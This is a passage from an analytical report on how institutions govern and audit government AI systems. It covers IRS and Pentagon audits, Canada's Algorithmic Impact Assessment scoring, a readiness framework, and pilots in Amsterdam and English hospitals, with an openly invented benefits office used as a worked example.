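The IRS had owners for individual use cases, and several bodies oversaw them, but GAO found that nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. The IRS estimated that the two units most involved with AI had spent over $58 million on it in the 2024 financial year.

One result was duplication. At least six use cases, from different suppliers and in five business units, extracted data from paper tax forms. Two other units each had a model for finding audit issues on the same tax form. Officials behind the newer model said they might have built on the older one if they had known about it.

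GAO also found a case where the officials responsible for a system had little say over it. The IRS cancelled the contract for a translation tool, and the officials responsible for the tool said nobody had consulted them. Staff who used it said it had advantages over the remaining translation tool, such as a glossary of tax terms that they could improve. The cancellation may still have been right, because the agency was paying for two similar tools. But officials don't meaningfully own a system if they learn of its cancellation only afterwards.

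The Pentagon did better on this subject. All ten components had taken at least one step to put governance in place for the selected use case, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a body can exist in guidance but rarely meet. The department's own Responsible AI council rarely met for months.

Auditors elsewhere found more basic problems. The Australian Taxation Office had not adequately defined who was responsible for AI across the organisation. Kenya's Auditor-General reported that the state did not own or control its new health information system, which was expected to cost about 104.8 billion Kenyan shillings. Even a properly appointed official there might be unable to change the software without the suppliers' agreement.

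### Risks that nobody had assessed

*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, including some high-impact uses that were already running.

The inspector general also found testing documents for only one of the five use cases. Managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they "did not prioritize" it, according to the report, quoted by FedScoop.

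At the Pentagon, four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. The tenets are six priorities that the department set in 2021, such as governance and a trained workforce. Suppliers build and testers test against requirements, which formally state what a system must do, so a principle that never becomes a requirement is easy to leave out of what gets built and tested. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials say the projects don't always closely adhere to the guidelines.

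Four of the ten also said they had not identified any operational risks. They may have looked and found none, or they may not have looked. Finding none would be plausible for a tool that summarises documents but worrying for a system that recognises targets.

Audits in the Netherlands and Australia both found that missing assessments were the norm. Dutch organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems they reported. At the Australian Taxation Office, 74% of the AI models in production had no completed data ethics assessment, although the office's own rules provided for one. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Dutch total included experiments and the two countries mean different things by an assessment.

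In Virginia, the auditor found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk, according to *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026). A state office had already published a template for assessing AI systems, but guidance could still be missing because a template only gives an agency questions to answer. Guidance would also explain which systems need an assessment, how to tell a serious risk from a minor one, who reads the completed form, and what happens if the answers are bad. Without it, an agency could fill in the template for a spelling checker and skip it for a benefits model.

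The auditor probably had something close to this in mind, since Palmer (2026), in *JLARC report*, reports that the auditor wanted risk-based criteria and timely updates. If the template did come with such instructions and agencies hadn't heard of it, the state would need better communication more than new rules.

### Systems that nobody was measuring

Seven of the Pentagon's ten respondents said their system's outputs would be monitored continuously after deployment, and the other three didn't know. Those three may have been the wrong people to ask, but if the person answering an auditor's questions about a system doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it, the monitoring probably has no clear owner.

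*Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the inspector general found the IRS's performance data on its deployed chatbots unreliable, which limited the agency's ability to tell whether they were working. The inspector general recommended a process for measuring the accuracy of the chat applications used in tax collection, according to *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026).

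Cohn (2026) points out in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. GAO counted 13 voice bots and chatbots for taxpayers in the June 2025 inventory. By the agency's figures, they handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from just over 5 million a year earlier. The inspector may have examined only some of these bots. If 1% of the 2025 sessions had ended with a wrong answer, that would be about 250,000 wrong answers, but the real rate is unknown because there is no reliable data.

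GAO also found that the IRS asked owners for some figures on a model's technical performance, but not on its contribution to the agency's goals. A model that selects tax returns for audit could score well on past data even if the resulting audits recover nothing.

In the Netherlands, organisations didn't know whether 35% of the AI systems they were using met expectations. In earlier, closer tests of nine algorithms, the Court of Audit found that only three met all its basic requirements, and that the police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will occur.

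### Too few people to do the work

Between January and May 2025, the IRS research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full time or part time, about a tenth of its staff. Some retired or resigned, and the agency dismissed others because they were still on probation. It later rehired some of the dismissed employees but assigned many of them to other work.

The smaller teams lost a larger share of their people. The AI governance team lost over three-quarters of its employees and contractors. The team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff, and the officer paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 AI use cases. The procurement office, which would have to find the AI hidden in contracts, lost over 40% of its people in two months.

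These losses caused some of the other gaps. In early 2025, the governance team stopped checking the quality of each inventory entry because it no longer had the staff. It then accepted entries that gave little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials reasonably argued that a partial entry was better than none, but accepting partial entries helps to explain the blank fields that GAO counted. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising tax returns because it might have nobody left to carry out the audits. Fewer audits would also mean less data for retraining the models that select returns for audit.

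The IRS had not worked out what AI skills it needed or planned how to get them. It was under a hiring freeze and intended to train existing staff, but GAO thought training would close only some of the gaps.

Skills shortages appear in almost every audit. In the UK survey, 70% of the bodies described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that it struggled to hire and develop AI staff and to comply with federal policies. The Virginia auditor recommended more expertise both for regulating the state's own AI and for drafting AI laws (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*). The Pentagon had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce. In 2023, GAO recommended a timeline for doing so, and the recommendation was still open as of September 2025.

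An agency has an interest in telling auditors that it needs more people, and it can easily complain about skills in a survey, so such claims deserve some scepticism. The IRS evidence is stronger because it includes counts of the staff who left and a specific check that stopped as a result.

### The recurring gaps

The table groups the findings by type. Its last column gives the earliest point at which someone could have found each gap, often well before the auditors did.

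| Gap | United States | Other countries | Earliest it could be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | IRS: 62 flawed entries and some tools missing. Pentagon: 378 uses, probably an undercount | Netherlands: 5% of systems in the public register. UK: 33 public records | Before deployment, if staff know that the system uses AI |
| Owner | IRS: nobody managing AI investments across the agency | Australia: responsibilities not adequately defined. Kenya: state does not own the system | Before deployment |
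| Risk assessment | IRS: some deployed high-impact uses not assessed. Pentagon: four of ten with no operational risks identified. Virginia: no guidance | Netherlands: missing for over half of systems. Australia: missing for 74% of models in production | Before deployment |
| Monitoring | IRS: unreliable chatbot data. Pentagon: three of ten unsure | Netherlands: performance unknown for 35% of systems in use | A missing plan before deployment, bad data only after |
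| Skills | IRS: 63 AI staff lost in one unit. Pentagon: workforce not defined | UK: a barrier for 70% of bodies | Before deployment |
| Redress | Not among GAO's questions about the IRS | Exposed mainly by inquiries and courts | Missing procedures before deployment, failures only after |

Incomplete inventories, missing risk assessments and skills shortages recur most clearly across countries. Monitoring problems appear in both the American and the Dutch audits. The evidence on ownership is more mixed, partly because auditors use the term differently. GAO asked who manages a whole portfolio, while Kenya's Auditor-General asked who holds the rights to the software.

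The row for redress is nearly empty, probably because auditors seldom looked for gaps there. GAO asked how the IRS used AI, how staff cuts would affect that use, whether the inventory was accurate, and whether the agency managed its AI strategically. None of these questions would reveal whether a taxpayer wrongly flagged by a model could get the mistake corrected. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair and in Robodebt, it took courts, journalists and special inquiries to establish how badly people had been treated when they objected.

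### Before deployment or after

Most of these gaps existed before deployment, and anyone could have found them then by asking a few questions, such as whether the system had an owner, a risk assessment and a monitoring plan. Auditors usually found them in systems that were already running, because audit offices mostly examine what an institution has done.

Auditors found some gaps while there was still time to fix them. The IRS listed 77 of its 126 active use cases as still in development, so GAO's findings about blank fields and duplication came early enough to affect many of them. The agency retired several overlapping tools for digitising forms and modernising code during the audit, although officials linked this to a wider review of IT projects. The Pentagon survey asked about future monitoring, so the three respondents who didn't know the answer could still have found out in time.

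A few faults appear only in live use. Nobody could have known before launch that the IRS would collect unreliable chatbot data, although the collection method could have been tested. Staff departures also open gaps in systems that were properly governed at launch. An institution that checked its systems only at deployment would have missed what happened to the IRS governance team in 2025.

### What audits can't establish

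Auditors rarely choose their cases at random. The Pentagon survey covered ten use cases out of at least 378, and GAO warned that the results don't generalise to the rest. If GAO had drawn the ten at random and found four without matching requirements, the true share across the department could plausibly have been anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Because the selection wasn't random, the results don't justify even that range.

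The way auditors select agencies can also hide the worst cases. For a review of generative AI, GAO reasonably chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using it, but this excluded any agency that had reported nothing while its staff were using chatbots. An earlier evaluation by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) addressed unreported use more directly. It recommended that the IRS use its traffic logs to identify visits to outside AI sites and then block those sites, so that staff would not accidentally reveal taxpayers' information.

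What auditors find also depends on their criteria. The four Pentagon projects without matching requirements failed to meet the department's own tenets, a failure that would have been impossible if the department had no tenets. Institutions that write detailed rules and keep registers therefore give auditors more to criticise than those that do neither. These audits don't show that the IRS governs AI worse than a tax agency that nobody has audited, or that the Netherlands, which has looked hardest, has the biggest problem.

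Much of the evidence is what officials told auditors. Some of it is fairly credible because it goes against the officials' own interest, such as the admission that they had not prioritised documentation. Pentagon respondents' assurances that their systems would be monitored are less credible, and auditors can't easily check promises about the future. Secrecy makes checking harder still, since auditors would face the same obstacles that respondents described. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that tools for Responsible AI weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency.

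Audits are also slow. GAO published its findings on the IRS inventory nine months after the inventory's date. In the meantime, the IRS had changed its AI policy, and GAO had to revise a recommendation that the new policy had already partly addressed. The Pentagon survey closed in August 2025, five months before the department adopted a strategy that put more emphasis on speed, so the ten projects may have improved or worsened since.

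Agencies can accept an auditor's recommendations without fixing the problems. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and the Pentagon accepted both of those in the October report. But GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing that were still open. Across the US government, a GAO review published in 2023 found that ten of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met only some, and one was exempt.

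The most serious limit is that auditors seldom measure harm. They count missing assessments, but documentation doesn't show whether a system treats everyone correctly. At the invented benefits office, an auditor could find a complete inventory entry, a named owner and a signed impact assessment, and give the flagging system a clean report. If the two reviewers were clearing only half of the false flags, the office would still be wrongly stopping 850 payments a month. The auditor would have to take a random sample of stopped payments and decide each case again from the file to discover this.

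Audit offices have reasons not to re-examine individual decisions often. It takes far longer than checking documents, it requires people who know benefits law, and the auditor may have no authority to replace an official's judgement. Checking documents is still worthwhile, because an institution that can't produce a risk assessment probably hasn't thought hard about risk. But until more auditors re-examine decisions, their reports will be much better evidence of which safeguards are missing than of how many people suffer as a result.

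## How to assess an institution's readiness

Auditors mostly find gaps in systems that are already running, so an institution needs a method for finding its own gaps before deployment. Two published methods would help the benefits office. Canada's federal government requires departments to score an automated system's risk, and the score determines how much scrutiny the system gets. Institutional Alignment Readiness, a framework from the Philippine school projects, is for judging whether an institution can cope with a particular system.

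### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. It is an online questionnaire about the system's risks and the department's plans for managing them. The result is an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

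The department does the assessment at the start of the design phase and repeats it before production to check that the answers fit the system it built. It must publish the final results and update them both on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

If the benefits office were a Canadian department, it would have to complete the assessment even though caseworkers confirm every flag. According to the secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. This broad scope avoids much of the American argument over what counts as a "principal basis".

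The secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the questions, several of which would raise the benefits office's risk score. The office's work attracts public scrutiny, fraudsters have a reason to manipulate the system, the supplier treats the algorithm as a trade secret, and a wrongly stopped payment can do damage that lasts for years. The office would gain mitigation points for logging which version of the model produced each flag, recording overrides, training staff about automation bias and giving claimants a way to challenge decisions.

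In the table, the numbers of questions and the maximum scores are real, but the benefits office's scores are invented.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **96** |
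| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 46 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **52** |

If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw impact score stands. If it is 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

- Level I: 0% to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
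- Level IV: 76% to 100%

The benefits office has 52 of 77 mitigation points, or 68%, so it gets no deduction. Its raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the flagging system at Level III.

The secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the safeguards for each level. The table gives the main differences in the 2023 text.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
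|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks on completion |
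| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes increase transparency, strengthen senior-level accountability and improve testing and monitoring. Under the secretariat's current instructions, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

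Under the 2023 text, the benefits office would need an expert to review the system before launch and would have to publish the review or a summary of it. Caseworkers would have to take a course, a human would have to make each final decision, and the department's most senior official would have to approve the system. (As an alternative to the expert, the office could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.)

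At every level, a department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The directive makes a senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for these duties, so a Canadian system should at least have a named person at that level who is accountable for it.

### How easily the level can change

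A department can move a system down a level by adding a few mitigation measures. With 61 mitigation points, or 79% of the maximum, the benefits office would get no deduction. With 62, it would get the full 15%, which would reduce its score from 96 to 81.6, or 48%, and move the system down to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the office would then no longer need a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system. Measures such as publishing its data quality procedures could therefore replace two more important safeguards.

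The deduction can lower a system's level only if its raw score is near a boundary, which between Levels III and II means a score from about 85 to 99. It can never lower a system by more than one level, so a department can't offset very serious risks with paperwork. Giving departments some reward for reducing risk is reasonable, but the reward would be safer if it didn't remove the requirement for a human decision.

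The treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. The secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. If the benefits office couldn't answer risk questions worth 12 points because its supplier wouldn't tell it enough about the product, its raw score would fall from 96 to 84, which is just under 50%, and the system would again drop to Level II. The problem is limited because some questions have an "unsure" option, including those on whether the training data are biased or represent the people the department serves. A better rule would be to score an unknown answer as the worst case until the department finds out.

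Adding up points also allows a low score in one area to offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact would have 60 points, only 36% of the total, and would need about 25 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Most systems with such serious effects would probably score those points, because they use personal data from several sources. Still, the data questions carry slightly more points than the impact questions, so a simple system that could do people serious harm might rank below a complicated one with milder effects.

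### What happens when departments score themselves

The department that wants the system also fills in the assessment form. There is little independent research on how accurately departments answer, but they publish their answers, so outsiders can check individual cases.

Employment and Social Development Canada has published assessments of two closely related projects for its unemployment insurance programme. The department has to recalculate benefits when it receives new information about a claim, which has created about 300,000 pieces of work a year since 2013. Both projects used a machine learning model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the "no change" cases and have officers focus on the others.

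Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the earlier project list a raw score of 27 and Level II, which requires peer review and a public notice. The results for the later project list a raw score of 30 but Level I, which requires neither. The department used a newer version of the form for the later project, and a higher maximum score in that version would explain the lower level.

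The department also changed its answers. It said the earlier project was in an area of intense public scrutiny, which added three points, but that the later one wasn't. It described the earlier model as replacing a human decision and the later one as supporting an officer, although both were meant to close claims that the model predicted would not change. These judgements may be defensible, since the later project added random manual checks of such claims. But nobody outside the department had to agree with them before they affected the score.

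Other answers in the later assessment suggest that nobody checked it closely. The department reported that the system would interface with other IT systems, but also that the information would stay in a closed system with no connection to any other. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain three ratings: how long the system's effects would last, how it would affect people's rights, and how it would affect equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. Reducing the backlog is a good reason to build the system, but it doesn't explain any of the ratings.

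The model's reported accuracy of 90% in identifying "no change" claims, the most important number in the two assessments, also needed more scrutiny. In the earlier assessment, the department estimated that only about 10% of recalculations changed anything. If the accuracy figure means that 90% of the claims the model labelled "no change" needed no change, the department could have done equally well by closing claims at random. If it means that the model found 90% of the claims that needed no change, it can't be used to work out how many people lost money because the department wrongly closed their claims.

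The department estimated a median loss of C$300 and an average of C$900 for people who should have received more, and rated the economic impact as "little to no impact". That rating may be fair for most of them, but an average three times the median suggests that a few would lose much more.

Peer review might have caught some of this, but it doesn't apply at Level I. At higher levels, departments select the reviewers themselves, according to the secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A department can choose a sympathetic reviewer, although it must publish the findings, which gives the reviewer some reason to be careful.

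Two assessments from one department can't show how common these problems are, but others have raised similar concerns. People consulted for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's third review of the directive asked for stronger oversight, better assessments that were easier to find, and a study of whether the existing requirements worked. The secretariat reported that participants in a later round thought departments consulted others and reviewed their assessments inconsistently. It responded with plans to require periodic revisions.

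The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, examined how the assessment works in practice. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which republished the report, the group interviewed two Treasury Board officials who had guided the design and an immigration lawyer who uses published assessments to understand the systems that affect clients' cases. The lawyer's experience is good evidence that publication helps people outside government, but three interviews are far too few to show whether departments usually answer the assessment's questions correctly.

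The secretariat could pick 30 published assessments at random, have independent reviewers answer the same questions from documentary evidence, and count how many systems would change level. This would be fairly cheap because the secretariat already tells departments to be ready to supply such evidence for their answers.

### Institutional Alignment Readiness

A department could fill in the Canadian form perfectly and still lack the people or money to use the system safely. Legara and colleagues designed their framework to find such gaps. They recommend that technical leads, compliance experts, front-line staff and an external reviewer assess the institution together before anyone authorises a pilot. The team should document its findings and revisit them at each later stage.

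The team looks at five dimensions. In plain terms, they are operational fit, data, human oversight capacity, lasting funds and legal basis. Any gap is one of three kinds:

- A blocking deficit means that deployment must not go ahead. The example that Legara and colleagues give is data sharing that may be unlawful.
- A scoping deficit means that the institution should limit the system to a pilot, for instance because it can train only a few operators.
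- A monitoring deficit means that deployment can go ahead while somebody tracks the problem.

The team then gives one of the framework's four verdicts, from "not ready" to "ready for broader deployment". There is no total score, so ample funding can't make up for an unlawful use of data.

The table applies this to the benefits office, with some invented details about its tests, budget and letters.

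| Dimension | What the team checks | What it finds | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational fit | Approvals, training, timing and fit with daily work | The owner can switch off the flags and staff are trained, but appeals may rise | Monitoring |
| Data | Access to enough suitable data about the people affected | The supplier has tested the system only on claims from other regions | Blocking |
| Human oversight capacity | Enough qualified reviewers, with authority to override | Two reviewers for work that needs six | Scoping |
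| Lasting funds | Money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | Nothing in the budget for retesting after the first year | Scoping |
| Legal basis | Privacy, consent, notice and ways to contest a decision | Claimants can appeal, but the office's letters don't give the reasons for stopping a payment | Blocking |

The benefits office is ready only for internal validation. The two blocking deficits rule out using the flags on live claims, but the office can still test them on closed cases, where no claimant is affected. That test would also provide the missing local results. If the results are good and the office fixes its letters, it could run a limited pilot on the 720 highest-scoring flags, the most that two reviewers can check properly in a month. It would need four more reviewers and a budget for retesting before it used all 2,000.

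How serious a gap in readiness is depends on the stage of deployment. Having only two reviewers limits the size of a pilot, but it should block full deployment.

### How the school projects shaped the framework

Legara and colleagues identified the five dimensions by asking what had held back the two projects in the Philippine school system. Legal questions were one reason the photo-based growth screening project took more than six further months to reach additional schools. Pupils' body measurements are close to health data, so the team had to settle the approvals and legal grounds for sharing them before it could collect a representative sample.

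The tool is for screening, not diagnosis, so it is useful only if a school can refer a child to somebody qualified. Legara and colleagues place the project between internal validation and a limited pilot. Whether it expands depends on the quality of the new data and on whether schools in more varied places can support the tool at the start of a school year.

The project that analyses children's speech for signs of learning risk has reached a limited pilot. Reviewers wanted the team to compare its results with the schools' existing screening before going further. Rules on ethics, consent and data retention determined which staff could legally see a child's risk score, which affected who could refer the child for help.

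Both projects suggest that institutions should often settle the legal questions first. If the benefits office hired four more reviewers and then learned that they weren't allowed to see claimants' tax records, the reviewers still couldn't check the flags properly.

### What each method misses

The Canadian questionnaire doesn't cover how many reviewers a department has, how long they get for each case, or who will pay for the system after launch. The benefits office would be at Level III whether it had two reviewers or six. It could also meet the requirement for a human to make the final decision even if a caseworker had only seven minutes per flag, which is too little time to check it properly. An expert reviewer might notice the problem, but the directive requires them to review the system, not the office's staffing.

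With the readiness framework, the team would notice the staff shortage as soon as it compared the number of flags with the reviewers' available hours. It would also see that there was no budget. The owner could then reduce the number of flags or ask for more money before launch.

The framework has no scale for how badly a system could harm people, so the office would assess a tool for booking meeting rooms on the same five dimensions as one that affects people's income. Legara and colleagues suggest that riskier systems may need stronger oversight and legal review, but they leave the details to future work. In Canada, a system's impact level already determines some of these requirements.

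A department that fills in the Canadian form also has to examine the product more closely. It must state whether any of the model's variables could stand in for protected characteristics, as a postcode can for ethnicity, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, and whether the records identify the version of the model behind each decision. The benefits office could have enough reviewers, money and legal authority and still use a model that unfairly flags people from poor neighbourhoods. Legara and colleagues deliberately left such faults out of the framework because they expect institutions to look for them in a separate technical evaluation, but an office that used the framework alone could miss them.

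The framework also does not cover whether the supplier can maintain the system, support audits and respond to incidents. Legara and colleagues propose a companion assessment for this. Until somebody develops one, the benefits office would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

The two methods work well together. The office could complete the Canadian form during design to decide how much scrutiny the system needs, then assess its own readiness before internal validation, the pilot and full deployment. The external reviewer could check the evidence for both, which would make it harder for the fraud team to inflate its own score.

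### How far to trust the readiness framework

Legara and colleagues want independent teams to try the framework in other sectors and countries before anyone recommends it for general use. They don't present it as a finished measuring instrument.

Legara and colleagues used the school projects to choose the five dimensions, so the dimensions' fit with those projects can't validate the framework. The projects also come from a single school system, and a hospital or an army might need other dimensions. Legara and colleagues mention community trust, political authorisation and whether systems can work together as possible additions. They left out conditions such as public trust in AI because a project team can't do much about them. This keeps the assessment practical, but a team could still benefit from knowing that the public is likely to reject a system.

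The lack of thresholds is a more immediate problem for the benefits office. One team might call having two reviewers a blocking deficit, while another calls it something to monitor. Legara and colleagues argue, reasonably, that two cases don't justify universal cut-offs and that the right standard depends on the system. But without thresholds, a manager keen to launch can describe every gap as minor. The office could set its own limits before it sees any results, such as not running a pilot unless reviewers clear at least 95% of the false flags in a test on closed cases.

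Nobody has yet tested whether the framework's verdicts predict what happens after deployment. This would be hard to test because institutions judged "not ready" may never deploy, so nobody would learn whether the system would have caused harm. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by giving assessors the documents that existed before past projects launched, hiding what happened next, and checking whether the verdicts distinguish the projects that went well from those that went badly. Documents from failed projects may be easier to obtain, since inquiries publish them, so the researchers would have to look hard for ordinary successes.

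The Canadian scores also lack a published test of this kind. Researchers could compare the impact levels with the information that the directive requires departments to publish on how effective their systems are. They would also need data on harm, such as the share of decisions that people successfully challenged, because a system can meet a programme's targets while treating some people unfairly.

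### Why maturity models and rankings answer a different question

A maturity model rates a whole organisation, so a good result can hide the one gap that matters for a particular system. If the benefits office scored five out of five for strategy, infrastructure, data and leadership, but one out of five for staff to review flags, it would average 4.2 despite being unable to check the flags.

National rankings of AI readiness are even less helpful for assessing a single institution. They compare countries on measures such as government strategy, digital infrastructure and skills. A government might use one to decide where to invest, but a national rank doesn't show whether a particular benefits office has enough reviewers.

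Armed forces often use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in operation. These levels rate the technology, not the institution that will use it. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model could reach level 7 (a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment) and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They propose five additional criteria for military AI, including governance and user readiness. These criteria are closer to what Legara and colleagues want to assess, but they still mainly address whether the system is fit for combat. A commander would also need to know whether a particular unit has the trained people, the time and the authority to overrule the system.

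## Whether to deploy before the gaps are closed

An honest assessment nearly always finds gaps, as it did at the benefits office. The office could close every gap before the flags affect anyone, or start small and close some of them along the way.

### The case for closing the gaps first

One argument for this position is that few officials will want to announce that a system was a mistake once their institution has signed a contract, moved staff and told a minister that it is coming. Under Legara and colleagues' framework, deployment is approved in stages for this reason.

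A pilot's errors harm the people in it, who often have no good way to object. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues report in the policy brief *Governing with AI* that only 35 countries have a framework for redress when a government AI system harms someone. They expect AI to entrench bias and opacity if a government adopts it without first redesigning the service and building its own capacity. Some of the harm is also permanent. Amnesty International describes families in the Dutch childcare benefits affair who lost jobs, homes and marriages, which a later payment can't restore.

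The same affair shows the risk of letting a system learn in use without oversight. According to Amnesty, nobody meaningfully oversaw how the Dutch risk model learned, and the result was a feedback loop that flagged non-Dutch nationals more often.

### The case for learning in use

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America and was a US deputy chief technology officer, makes a well-known argument against heavy procedure in *Recoding America* (2023). Pahlka argues that officials get into trouble much more often for skipping a step than for delivering a bad service. Each layer of an agency therefore reads the rules more strictly than the layer above, until advice becomes a requirement. For example, software for controlling GPS satellites had to include a component that slowed it down because general guidance on linking computer systems had become a mandate. Pahlka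 would rather have teams try small versions with real users and correct them.

On this view, a long readiness checklist mostly produces paperwork. It also delays services, and the people waiting for a scan or a benefit decision are easy to overlook because auditors don't report on systems that were never launched. Régis and colleagues also partly agree. They call it a mistake to wait until every risk is gone, because the public sector would fall further behind the private sector and lose more of the public's confidence.

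Current US policy leans towards using AI. OMB's April 2025 memorandum pushes agencies to remove barriers to it. The memorandum keeps minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, but agencies can certify some small pilots to run without them.

Whether to deploy before the gaps are closed depends on the system. The decision rests largely on whether live use would reveal faults that tests would miss, whether the institution could really stop using the system, and whether the system would help the people waiting for it. Programmes in Amsterdam, England and Utah provide some evidence on each question.

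### What Amsterdam learned from its pilot

Few welfare models have gone through as many checks as Amsterdam's Smart Check. The city tested it for bias, corrected the bias it found and consulted widely, but the live pilot still produced a new bias in the opposite direction. Stricter checks beforehand would probably not have caught this, so the pilot is good evidence that some faults appear only in use.

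The city could also have predicted that the model would flag too many applicants, because justified investigations were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applications. The city used a risk score of 0.56 as its threshold, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher one would easily have fixed the problem.

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant, and no pilot could decide that for it. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model:

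| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but on the third row's measure, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If investigations are justified more often in one group than in another, an imperfect model generally can't treat both groups equally on all three measures, so narrowing one gap tends to widen another. Amsterdam chose the second row's measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its correction for nationality then made the model less fair to full-time parents.

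Stopping the pilot returned applicants to manual screening, which was also unfair. The city found that caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch nationals more often than others. The pilot's errors were skewed the same way. An institution should therefore measure how its existing process performs before assuming that keeping it is safer than deploying AI.

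It is still unclear how well Smart Check performed. The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' findings were much less favourable. The city could have made the comparison clearer by sending a random fifth of applications through the old process alone.

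The people closest to the pilot judged it very differently. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed it, believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner, had advised the city informally for almost two years. Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that de Zwart nearly fell off a chair in February 2023 when he heard that the city meant to score every welfare application. Groot Wassink's power to end the pilot mattered a great deal, because de Koning had reasons to continue it and de Zwart could not stop it.

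Amsterdam found bias in its model because it looked for it, and would not have learned much from simply using the model. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### What delay cost in English hospitals

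In July 2023, NHS England began a £21 million programme to put AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied the programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, using 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

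NHS England expected contracts by November 2023. The three regional networks that the researchers studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. Clinical use was due to start in December 2023 but began at the first sites in May 2024. By June 2025 the tools were running in 43 trusts, which left 23 without them a year and a half after the planned start.

Some of the causes resemble those Pahlka describes. Each trust had its own approval process, and many couldn't or wouldn't accept a form that didn't match their template. Some approval meetings were held infrequently. The regional networks chose the tools but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Suppliers sent selection panels so much technical material that members risked missing the important parts. Every panel had to consider equity, but interviewees said this generally didn't change the choice, and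 some called it box-ticking.

Other work was worth delaying deployment for. Staff tested the tools on old images, then ran them in "shadow mode", where the output didn't affect any patient. People reviewing hazards at one site asked how the hospital would make sure staff were trained before they used the AI, since the hospital didn't control individual access to the diagnostics system. The site decided to keep a training log.

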